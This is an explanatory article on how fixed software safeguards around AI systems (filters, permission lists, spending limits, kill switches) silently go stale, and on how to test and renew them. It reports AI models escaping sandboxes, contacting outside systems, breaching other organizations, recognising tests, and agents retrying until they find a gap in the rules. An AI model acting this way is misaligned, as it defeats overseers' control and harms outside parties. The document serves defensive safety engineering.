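Most fixed safety layers around AI systems are software, so they do not corrode, crack, dry out or run flat like the parts in the earlier cases. But they can stop protecting people, because their written rules depend on the tools, data formats and machines around them, and those change.

### What the layers do

| Layer | What it does on a demand | Example of a latent fault |
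|---|---|---|
| Envelope check with a backup controller | Hands control to a simpler program | The limits assume better brakes than the car now has |
| Emergency stop | Halts motion or cuts the power | A relay's contacts have welded together |
| Rule-based output filter | Blocks text that matches a pattern | The match never reaches the step that blocks |
| Permission list | Refuses tools or data that are not allowed | The rule names a tool that no longer exists |
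| Spending or rate limit | Stops further transactions above a set amount | Nobody connected the limit to the payment system |
| Network isolation | Blocks connections to outside computers | Someone left a route open |
| Automatic shutdown | Stops the whole system when a reading crosses a limit | The reading comes from a sensor that has stuck |

The envelope check with a backup controller, which engineers call the Simplex architecture, is the most elaborate of these. Suppose a learned program flies a drone efficiently but unpredictably. A second program can only level the drone, slow it down and land it, and is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A monitor compares the drone's height, speed and tilt with a safe envelope, and hands control to the simple program if the drone is about to leave that envelope. The monitor has to do this while the simple program can still recover the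 drone.

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives the condition for a car's automatic emergency braking to be safe. Let S be the safety envelope, a set of situations known to be safe, and let EB(S) be the situations that braking can lead to from S. Braking is safe if EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that it never takes the car out of the envelope.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) detailed a similar design for Britain's defence science laboratory. They wrote templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In their example, guards monitor a sensor that relies on machine learning. One guard checks the surroundings, another the internal state of the learned component, and a third whether its inputs and outputs stay within bounds. If a guard detects a problem, conventional software slows the vehicle, halts it or sends it back to its starting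 point.

AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools, more often have permission lists. In *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running such agents, the software allows each proposed action, refuses it or asks a person. *ActGov* (2026) starts each task with only the tool permissions the task needs, then applies further rules to each action.

### Why learned classifiers are different

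Many AI safeguards are themselves trained models. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to delete every file depends on the surrounding text, although the command is irreversible whatever the text. A fixed rule against the command would block it every time.

A fault in a learned classifier is harder to define than a fault in a fixed filter. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that data determines how a learned component behaves, whereas conventional software follows written instructions. A classifier that misses 3 percent of dangerous messages may be working as well as it did when it was released. Engineers can estimate that error rate, but no single part is broken and no repair would make the classifier perfect. If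 a fixed filter stops blocking a phrase it was written to block, something specific has gone wrong, and someone can find and fix it.

Bloomfield and colleagues kept machine learning out of their guards because it would have made the guards more complex and perhaps impossible to verify. The guards needed more assurance than the sensor they monitored.

Learned and fixed checks often work together. A program may use a language model to classify an action as safe or unsafe, then use ordinary code to read the model's reply and block the action if it is unsafe. The model's classification is learned, but the code that handles the reply is fixed and can have its own latent fault.

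### How a rule goes out of date

A program can become wrong without any change to its code. Suppose a car's emergency braking starts 30 meters from an obstacle. At 20 meters per second (72 km/h), a car that can slow by 8 meters per second every second needs 25 meters to stop. Later its tires wear, and on a wet road it can slow by only 5 meters per second every second. It now needs 40 meters to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 10 meters per second. The braking code has not changed, but the condition that Rueß and Burton set for it no longer holds.

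Tool names cause similar problems for AI agents. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into fixed rules, each tied to named tools. One example is an airline's rule that blocks an agent from changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket. Before the rule takes effect, the software confirms that the flight-changing tool exists and accepts the booking number the rule needs. If the airline later introduces a second tool that does the same job, the rule will still work for the old tool but will not cover the new one unless someone adds the tool to it.

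The effect then depends on how the software handles an action that no rule covers. In *VEPA* (2026), a method for updating such rules, the policy gives no decision in that case. If the surrounding software allows the action by default, the gap is latent. If it refuses by default, the new tool doesn't work and somebody complains, so the gap is evident in Nowlan and Heap's sense. But refusing by default also gives staff who need the blocked tools a reason to ask for an exception. *LEANGUARD* (2026), for example, stops calls to tools whose effects it cannot model, such as general operating-system commands, and these made up 13 percent of the calls it stopped in one set of tests.

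Updating the rules can also create faults. *VEPA* warns that a rule added to fix one failure may overturn decisions that the earlier rules got right.

A new version of the AI model can also make a safeguard obsolete. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a kind of guard that switches to a backup when the learned component's confidence falls below a threshold. The confidence value is not a probability, so engineers have to find the right threshold by testing, and test again whenever the model changes. If they kept the old threshold, the guard would still appear to work normally, but it might switch too late or hardly ever.

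The same report lists ways a safety argument can fail, including a monitor that "becomes out of date" as sensors adapt or wear, or as the surroundings change. It shows that specialists foresaw the problem in 2021, before AI agents were common. Because it came from workshops with experts rather than records of failures, it doesn't show how often the problem happens.

### Evidence that never reaches the decision

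*Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) provides more direct evidence from the public repair histories of software for building AI applications. Liao searched these histories for cases in which a safety monitor was running but never received the information it needed, or its result never reached the place where it was needed.

In one case, a filter found a forbidden pattern in a model's output. The surrounding software had no instruction to block matching output, so it let the output through. In another example, a filter inspects one field of each request, but a newer type of request carries the user's text in a different field, so the filter checks an empty field and finds nothing wrong.

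Liao confirmed each case by placing a harmless marker, such as a made-up password, where the repair had changed the software. He then ran the versions from before and after the repair, and counted the case only if the old version missed the marker and the new one caught it. He found 18 cases in 11 projects, and in 14 of them the fault affected an enforcement step, such as blocking an output or pausing for approval. For five representative cases, he also checked that ordinary tests of the application passed despite the fault.

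These figures do not show how common such faults are, because Liao chose cases that he could reproduce reliably. A random batch of 55 accepted software changes contained no confirmed case, which is consistent with a rate of zero or of about 5 percent. He also did not show that any of the 18 safeguards had once worked and later stopped. Eight of them involved new types of input that an existing policy should have covered, and some of the others may have been faulty from the start. The result for the user is the same either way, but a thorough test at installation could have missed only faults that arose later.

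### Safeguards that allow everything when they crash

A safeguard fails open if it lets everything through when it crashes, and fails closed if it blocks everything. Programmers sometimes make filters fail open so that a crash doesn't stop the whole service. A fail-open filter that crashes on every message looks just like one that finds nothing wrong.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, fails closed for ordinary actions, meaning that the robot rejects a command if the checking program crashes or has out-of-date information. *AuthGuard-R* warns against letting a robot carry out the model's raw command just because the checker is down. Emergency actions, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous force, have separate rules, because a robot that needs permission to stop could keep moving when the checker fails.

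Even a check that runs properly may test the wrong thing. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. For each place, they compared the checks in the code with a list of checks the task required, drawn up without access to the code. At 82 percent of the places, the program checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3 percent met every requirement on the list. One coding agent ran model-written programs without approval or isolation, although its documentation called the feature "sandboxed".

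The 5.3 percent figure overstates the danger, because many missing checks affect only quality. The researchers found 60 ways that some of the gaps might lead to harm, and 38 of them worked when tested. Adding the missing check in code stopped all 38.

Some stop functions are incomplete from the start. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested approval steps, cancellation and time limits in six widely used agent frameworks. Five of the six could pause for approval before an action, but in all five, another action from the same step could still go ahead during the pause. Khan did not count this as aging, or necessarily as a bug, since some developers may have intended it. But an operator who presses "reject" would reasonably assume that nothing else has happened in the meantime.

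In realistic customer-service tasks, the models Khan tested made their changes one at a time, so the gap did not show. A newer model that makes several changes at once could expose it, even if the framework stays the same. Khan is the paper's only author, but he has released his test programs for others to check.

### Exceptions, old components and missed copies

Strict safety rules can reduce the number of tasks a system completes. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, ran 225 trials with five sets of rules for automated tools. The strictest set prevented 68 percent of violations and the loosest prevented none, but task completion fell from 36 percent under the loosest set to 7 percent under the strictest. The trials included deliberately introduced faults, so completion would probably fall less in ordinary work. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small fixed checks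 raised the completion rate on one benchmark because they blocked mistakes that would have made the task impossible to finish.

When a rule blocks useful work, somebody usually makes an exception. Suppose a company raises an AI agent's payment limit from $1,000 to $50,000 for one large purchase in March, and nobody lowers it afterwards. The limit still blocks a payment of $60,000, so it seems to be working. A year later, the person who approved the exception has left, and the known exception has become a latent fault. *Agentao* addresses a related problem by keeping broader permissions from overriding restrictions for a particular task.

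Safeguards also contain software that other people wrote. A company that installs a filter in January may learn in June that a library inside it has a security flaw. The flaw was there all along, but attackers now know about it too. Installing the repaired version promptly is also risky, because the new version may change a data format the filter depends on. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend weighing the risk of updating against the risk of not updating.

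Large systems often keep several copies of the same rule. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives the example of an administrator who lowers a filter's alarm threshold from 0.8 to 0.75. If the new value reaches two parts of the system but not a third, the third keeps using 0.8 and gives no error message.

Isolation is particularly hard to judge during normal operation, because a computer with an open route to the internet behaves like an isolated one until something uses the route. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its AI models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

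The safety layers around robots can also have the hardware faults described in earlier sections. A robot's emergency stop may cut power to the motors through a relay like the one in the invented example. If the control software also halts the arm whenever someone presses the button, the arm will stop even if the relay is stuck, and anyone watching will think the emergency stop works. The stuck relay matters only if the software also fails, because then pressing the button won't stop the arm.

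### Knight Capital, 2012

The best-documented latent software fault of this kind was in an automated trading system that involved no AI. On August 1, 2012, the system, run by the American stockbroker Knight Capital, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the case in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

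Knight's system divided each customer's order into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares already traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counting code to another part of the system and didn't retest Power Peg. If used after that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was complete, but nobody noticed the fault because nobody was using the feature.

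In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

On the morning of August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the switch started Power Peg. Power Peg's counter had been useless for about seven years, so the server kept sending orders that customers no longer needed. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which left Knight with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion.

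An internal system began e-mailing Knight staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled", at about 8:01 that morning, and sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. As with the moisture reading at North Hyde, a computer recorded the problem, but the record didn't lead to a repair.

Once trading began, the staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which brought back the old Power Peg code there and made things worse.

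Knight's other safeguards did little to limit the loss. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a position limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. A monitoring screen showed the growing positions but not the limits, sounded no alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Another control capped order prices, but it did not apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

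Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011. According to the SEC, the company mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. Checking that existing safeguards work does not show whether any are missing.

The case combines several kinds of fault. The counter was a true latent fault. The unconnected position limit was closer to a missing safeguard, and it probably added more to the loss, because an automatic stop would have limited the damage from any fault in the order system. The SEC thought a second check of the servers could have averted the events, and a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter.

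Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets. The firm neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and no court tested them.

### What carries over from hardware

The idea of a hidden function applies well here, because Knight's counter and Liao's disconnected filters could fail without changing anything people saw in ordinary use.

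Safety layers around AI can also have common-cause failures. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a sensor and its guard may both fail if they depend on the same input data. Similarly, two output filters from different companies offer less protection than they seem to if both read the same field of a message, because both will miss the text if it moves to another field.

Demands are rare for only some layers. An emergency stop may go years without one, but a permission list can face many in a day. In *LEANGUARD*'s tests without safeguards, a language model acting as judge found a rule violation in 9.7 percent of customer-service tasks. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 tasks a day would place about 97 demands on its safeguard. The real figure is probably lower, because the benchmark is designed to test difficult rules.

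Frequent demands would soon reveal a stuck relay, but they might not reveal a failed permission rule, because an improper refund looks much like a proper one. If the rule stopped working for 30 days, the agent in the example could break the company's policy about 2,900 times before anyone noticed. For such a layer, the number of violations during the exposure time is more informative than the PFD.

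### What mostly does not carry over

The constant failure rate fits software poorly, because a rule usually fails when something around it changes. If each change has a chance q of disabling the safeguard without notice, the chance that it has failed after n changes is

F(n) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q, the chance that an update introduces a fault, is 0.5 percent, the chance of a fault after a year is 23 percent with weekly updates and 0.5 percent with a single update. Both values of q are invented, and no published study gives a reliable one. In reality, the chance also depends on the update, since a new AI model is far more likely to disrupt a safeguard than a spelling correction is. The owner of a software safeguard can therefore misjudge the risk by going by the calendar, because two years without changes may add little risk and one afternoon's upgrade may add a lot.

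This can happen even to a system that its owner never updates, because its users, its data and the outside services it relies on can still change.

Copies of software are also much less independent than copies of a relay. With yearly tests, the invented relay had an average PFD of 0.0044, so a company with 1,000 of them would have about four stuck at any time. If 1,000 AI agents share one filter program with the same PFD, all of them have the fault 0.44 percent of the time, and none has it the rest of the time. The average is the same, but a fault in the shared filter leaves the whole fleet unprotected at once.

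Installing the same filter twice hardly helps, because both copies fail together (β = 1 in the beta-factor formula). Copies can fail separately if their configurations differ, as the eighth server at Knight did. The seven good servers did not help, because the bad server's orders still reached the market.

The largest difference is that demands on an AI safeguard may depend on its faults. A stuck safety relay does not make a machine more likely to overheat, but an AI agent that meets a refusal may try another way to finish its task, which can lead it to a fault in the safeguard. Designers often want the agent to try another way. *NOMOS*, for example, tells the agent which rule blocked an action so that it can make a new plan.

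Suppose 50 rules each block a different way of doing something forbidden, and one has stopped working without anyone noticing. A system that tries one way at random has a 2 percent chance of getting through. If it tries ten different ways, the chance is 20 percent, and if it tries all 50, it is certain to get through. This can happen without any intent to do harm, as long as the system keeps trying after it is blocked. The share of rules that work, 98 percent in this case, would therefore badly overstate the protection.

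An attacker can also deliberately create the conditions that expose a latent fault. In Khan's experiments, the gap in the approval step stayed hidden during realistic customer-service tasks, but text planted by an attacker triggered it reliably. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) calculated from ordinary use would have been close to zero, even though the safeguard failed reliably under attack.

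## Testing and renewing fixed safety layers around AI systems

When a spending limit stops working, no alarm goes off, so someone has to check it by trying to exceed it. The proof tests that engineers use on valves and relays work well for this. A tester sends a payment above the limit through the real system and checks that no money moves.

### How to test a software safeguard

The work starts with a list of protective functions. For a spending limit, one might be that no payment above $1,000 leaves the company's account without a person's approval. This wording specifies what must happen at the account, because a program can detect that a payment is too large and still fail to stop it. Knight Capital's position limit was not connected to the system that sent the orders, so it could have passed a test of its own without being able to stop any of them.

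For each function, the tester needs a harmless violation, an action that the layer must block but that does no damage if it gets through.

| Layer | Harmless violation | Where to look for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | A payment of $1,001 to another account the company owns | The bank's records for both accounts |
| Output filter | A made-up password in the model's output | The user's screen |
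| Permission list | A forbidden command to delete a dummy file | The dummy file |
| Network isolation | A connection to an outside computer the company owns | The outside computer's log |
| Emergency stop | A press of the button while the arm moves slowly in an empty area, with the software stop switched off | The power at the motors |
| Automatic shutdown | A false reading above the limit, fed in at the sensor | Whether the whole system stops, and how fast |
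| Envelope check with a backup controller | Simulated readings of a drone about to leave its envelope | Whether the backup takes over in time |

The tester has to check whether the action was actually stopped. A log entry that reads "blocked" is weak evidence of this, because the faults Liao reproduced included monitors whose results never reached the step that should have acted on them.

Even a blocked payment may have failed for a reason other than the limit, such as a closed receiving account, so the tester should also send a payment of $999, which ought to arrive. If neither payment arrives, the tester has learned nothing about the limit.

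It is better to send a test violation straight to the layer than to ask the AI model to attempt it, because the model might refuse and leave the layer untested. But the violation must enter at the same point and in the same format as the model's own requests. Otherwise the layer could pass the test even if its filter checks a field that is empty in every real request.

Layers that back each other up need separate tests, as redundant relays do. Every server that enforces the rule also needs its own test. Only one of Knight's eight servers lacked the new code, so testing any of the other seven would not have revealed the omission.

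A test record should give the result from before anyone fixes anything, and the versions of the model, the tools and the configuration. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends keeping records of its agents' activity in storage that nobody can overwrite. The same kind of storage would suit test records.

Tests should run after every change to the model, the tools, the configuration or the list of exceptions, ideally before the change goes live. They should also run on a schedule, because a payment provider or another outside service may change something without notice.

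### A stop system for research at OpenAI

In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got around the internet restrictions of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

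NDTV does not report what caused the failure. A rehearsal with a planted alert and a harmless run might have shown beforehand that such an alert did not lead to a stop.

OpenAI has since built a central stop for its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job gets an identifier. When a job asks for model output, the software that runs the model first checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if someone has stopped it. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly reuses stored copies of earlier permissions to handle the traffic.

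This check is a fixed layer, although the monitor that can trigger it is an AI model. It also doesn't depend on the job's own code to comply. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's process may keep running after it loses permission, so a program that a model has already started could continue to do damage.

If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses requests for output until Control Room works again. By November 2026 this applied to research on OpenAI's most capable models, known as frontier models, and the company was extending it to other research. A complete breakdown is an evident fault because researchers lose access to their models and complain.

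A model that runs without requesting permission from Control Room would still be a latent fault. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, says OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system. Another possible latent fault is a stored permission that never expires. A tester could look for this by starting a harmless job, ordering it to stop and timing how long the job keeps receiving output.

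CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped a job. The system also doesn't cover customer-facing services. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays OpenAI's statement that those services run on a more centralized setup with its own emergency procedures.

### How often to test a spending limit

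Suppose, as an invented example, that changes silently disable an AI agent's spending limit once in two years on average, and that the agent tries to exceed the limit ten times a year. With λ for the rate of faults, d for the rate of demands and τ for the time between tests, the number of demands a year that meet a disabled limit is

N = d × [1 − (1 − exp(−λτ))/(λτ)]

The part in square brackets is the average PFD from the relay example.

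| Time between tests | Share of time the limit is disabled | Demands a year that meet a disabled limit |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 21 percent | 2.1 |
| Six months | 12 percent | 1.2 |
| One month | 2.1 percent | 0.2 |
| One week | 0.5 percent | 0.05 |
| One day | 0.07 percent | 0.007 |

With yearly tests, the limit would have no fault in about six years out of ten. In a year with a fault, about five excessive payments would go through on average. With daily tests, about one excessive payment would go through every 146 years. A program can run the daily test automatically, so the extra protection may cost very little.

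The calculation assumes that nobody discovers the fault when an excessive payment goes through. If the first such payment always led someone to the fault, each fault could let only one through, and the number could never exceed 0.5 a year. Discovery after the first payment may be realistic when the payment is large and an accountant checks it, but it is much less so for an improper refund.

It also assumes that faults arrive at a constant rate. In practice, most faults probably arrive with changes. If the company tests all its own changes before release, and outside changes cause only a quarter of the faults, monthly tests would leave about 0.05 demands a year instead of 0.2.

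This calculation assumes that repair is immediate. If repair takes two days and the agent keeps making payments during that time, repairs add 0.027 unprotected demands a year. That is four times as many as undetected faults contribute under daily testing, so the company would do better to suspend payments during repairs than to test more often.

The least realistic assumption is that the test finds every fault. If it misses 10 percent of faults and nobody finds them in three years of service, they contribute about 0.7 demands a year on average, and even daily tests would not bring the total below that. Testing with a wider range of violations would help far more than testing more often.

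Finally, demands have to be independent of faults. An AI agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task may make all ten of the year's attempts in one afternoon, just after the limit has failed.

### What 300 passed tests show

If a layer fails on a share p of demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

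(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a safety layer passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure probability is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 passes without a failure. If the layer fails one of the 300 tests, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent, and fixing the cause doesn't lower it until the repaired layer passes a new series of tests.

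The bound holds only for inputs like those tested. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, give a formula that shows why. They define the probability of failure on demand as

PFD = Σ 1{failure on x} × Op(x)

The sum covers every possible input x, and 1{failure on x} is 1 if the system fails on that input and 0 otherwise. Op(x), called the operational profile, is the probability that x occurs in real use. The definition comes from work on neural networks, but it also suits a fixed layer.

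A fixed rule normally gives the same answer to the same input, so sending the same payment 300 times tests it only once. Suppose the spending limit ignores currency and 5 percent of excessive payments are in a foreign currency. If all 300 test payments are in dollars, the layer passes every time, although its true probability of failure on demand is 5 percent. If the tester instead picks 300 at random from real attempts at excessive payments, the chance of missing the problem is about one in five million.

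OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, then built new tests from those failures. It concluded that tests should match the kind and length of tasks in actual use.

A pass is also weak evidence of how a system normally behaves if it behaves differently under test. The company may have exempted its own accounts from the limit, or its test payments may go to a dummy bank. Some AI models recognize tests, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI advises developers to track this and set thresholds that block further work. If a cautious model made all 300 attempts, the results may reflect its behavior during tests more than the strength of the safeguard.

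The 1 percent bound also doesn't hold against someone who is looking for a gap, because that person doesn't choose inputs at random. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more suitable kind of test, in which teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. This may reveal routes that nobody thought to list, but failed attempts by today's models don't show that stronger ones would also fail.

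A company could also use 300 passes to make its own estimate of q, the probability in the earlier formula that a software update disables the safeguard. If it tests the safeguard after each of 300 comparable updates and finds no fault, q is below about 1 percent. With weekly updates, though, a q of 1 percent still means a 41 percent chance of at least one fault in a year.

### Testing the tests

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see whether the safeguards or the tests respond. To estimate test coverage, a company's engineers could introduce faults into a copy of the system, such as disconnecting the spending limit, renaming the payment tool or changing the data format, and run the usual test after each one. If the test caught 18 of 20 faults, the estimated coverage would be 90 percent, although the true figure could plausibly be from 68 to 99 percent.

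Regression testing repeats old tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. OpenAI did something similar after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors in place. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the original breach.

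That result is encouraging, but the company ran the test itself, on one known incident that its engineers had already studied closely. The monitors also rely partly on AI models, so the result doesn't show how well fixed layers work. An alert also helps only if it leads to a stop, and the stop took 2.5 hours in September.

Liao's comparison of software from before and after a repair comes closer to a regression study of fixed safeguards, but his 18 cases can't show how often updates break them. There seems to be no public measurement of that rate, or of how much scheduled testing reduces it. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents and similar systems. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time, while 105 dealt with how well the systems behave. One person screened the papers, and the study didn't judge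 their quality, so the counts show only where researchers have worked.

### Expiry dates for software rules

A rule ages as its assumptions become outdated, so replacing it with an identical copy does nothing, unlike replacing a worn seal with an identical new one.

The owner of the spending limit could write down the assumptions it depends on, which are that the agent can pay only through one tool, all amounts are in dollars, and the bank rejects any payment without an approval code. Each assumption would then have a date by which someone must confirm it and a list of events that make it expire early, such as the addition of a second payment tool.

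Bloomfield and colleagues use a related idea, the defeater, which is a reason why a claim might not hold, for instance that the tests covered too little. They write defeaters into their safety arguments and then try to resolve them. The owner of a rule could use defeaters to trigger a review.

When an assumption expires, the rule based on it has to stay in force, but the agent should no longer be able to pay without a person's approval. If the spending limit switched off at midnight, the expiry date would create the fault it was supposed to prevent.

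An exception, by contrast, should end automatically unless someone renews it. In the earlier example, a company raised an agent's limit to $50,000 for one purchase and nobody lowered it afterward. If the increase had been set to expire on March 31, the limit would have returned to $1,000 by itself.

Companies should also remove rules and features that no longer do anything, since Knight's old trading feature caused damage nine years after the firm stopped using it. But a rule that has never blocked anything may not have been needed yet, like a smoke alarm in a house that has never had a fire. A better sign that a rule is obsolete is that no harmless test violation can trigger it, perhaps because the tool it names no longer exists. Even then, before deleting the rule, someone should check whether a newer tool needs the same protection.

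### What happens when a test is late

Some tests will be late, perhaps because the bank's test service is down or the only person who understands the limit is away. The deferral record should name an owner and give the reason, the original due date and a new deadline. The North Hyde case suggests also recording the number of earlier deferrals and any other known faults in the same system. Another check can replace a late test only if it could find the same faults.

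If the deadline passes, the AI system should automatically lose some of its permissions. The reduction must not depend on the untested layer. Lowering the spending limit from $1,000 to $100 would achieve nothing if the limit has stopped working. The company could instead revoke the agent's access at the bank, or keep only a small balance in the account.

For the invented payment limit, the chance of a hidden fault is about 4 percent one month after a successful test and 8 percent after two months. Delaying a test for a short time is therefore tolerable if a single excessive payment would do little harm.

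OpenAI has a similar rule for alerts, with a much shorter time limit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The September run went on for about 2.5 hours, so if the rule applied to it, staff did not follow it.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the company's later guidelines call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The countdown to a pause should continue until someone makes a decision, even if someone has opened the alert.

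Reducing an AI system's permissions is usually easier than grounding an aircraft or switching off a transformer. An agent that handles refunds can pass them to people for a day. But a car can't safely lose its driving software at 100 km/h, and a hospital may depend on a system that nobody can replace at short notice. In such cases, the owner has to arrange the fallback in advance, and the deadline should take effect at a safe moment, such as before the next trip.

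### The case against frequent updates

Every update can disable a safeguard, so constant renewal could do more harm than good. If each update has a 0.5 percent chance of introducing a fault, the invented figure used earlier, weekly updates give a 23 percent chance of at least one fault in a year. Tests can also introduce faults, such as an exemption left in place for the test account. Staff who receive a test alert every morning may start to ignore real alerts.

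Renewing an assumption usually requires no new code. For example, someone confirms that the agent still has only one payment tool, signs the record and leaves the program unchanged. Most updates come instead from companies adopting new models and tools.

Regression tests make those updates safer. If the tests catch 90 percent of the faults before release, the yearly chance in the example falls from 23 percent to about 2.6 percent.

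A staged release limits the damage from the remaining faults. Suppose a company with 1,000 agents gives a new version of the safety layer to 50 of them for a day, then tests it with known violations. If the test reveals a fault, 50 agents have been without protection for a day. With a full release and monthly tests, all 1,000 would be unprotected for about 15 days on average, or 300 times as many agent-days. The test with known violations is essential because a silent fault would otherwise look like a successful trial.

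A staged rollout has its own danger because two versions run side by side for a while. Knight's loss began this way, and restoring the old code made it worse. A company therefore needs to check that the two versions are safe together and rehearse rolling back to the old one.

Diverse layers help when both of these measures fail. If the bank applies its own cap, written by different people and based on different data, an excessive payment gets through only when both limits have failed. If each limit has the same fault rate, is tested monthly and fails independently of the other, about 0.006 demands a year would get past both, compared with 0.2 for a single limit. If 10 percent of each limit's faults disable both, the figure rises to about 0.025, which is still one eighth of the rate for a single limit.

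The objection is a good reason not to rewrite safeguards that work, but they still need testing because their surroundings change even when the safeguards stay the same.

### What standards and regulators require

Functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 were built around equipment that malfunctions. Bensalem and colleagues contrast them with ISO 21448, which covers hazards in road vehicles that arise from limited performance or an incomplete specification, without any malfunction. An outdated rule often poses this kind of hazard, since its code still runs as written. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that guidelines for systems with learned components gave only high-level principles and left the methods to interpretation.

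ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, covers conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. It offers guidance but sets no requirements. In aviation, ASTM F3269 describes run-time assurance, which works much like the envelope check with a backup controller.

Bloomfield and colleagues cite UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, as an example of a standard that sets goals and expects a structured safety case, but lets the developer choose how to meet those goals. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context. A new tool or a new group of users can therefore undermine the safety case even if the system is the same.

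The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life and to let a human overseer interrupt it. The Act does not specify how often individual safeguards must be tested.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company handles severe risks under the Act and a California law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk.

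Reviewing on a fixed schedule and whenever changes trigger a review is the right pattern, but a company can review a report without testing any filters. If it tested the spending limit in the invented example only at each six-monthly review, the limit would still be disabled for about 1.2 demands a year.

Medical devices have stricter rules. Mirto and colleagues note that EU law requires monitoring of devices after sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make to an AI-enabled device. Its broader guidance on managing such devices over their lifetime is still a draft. Mirto and colleagues argue that engineers lack agreed methods for producing the evidence these documents call for.

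### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

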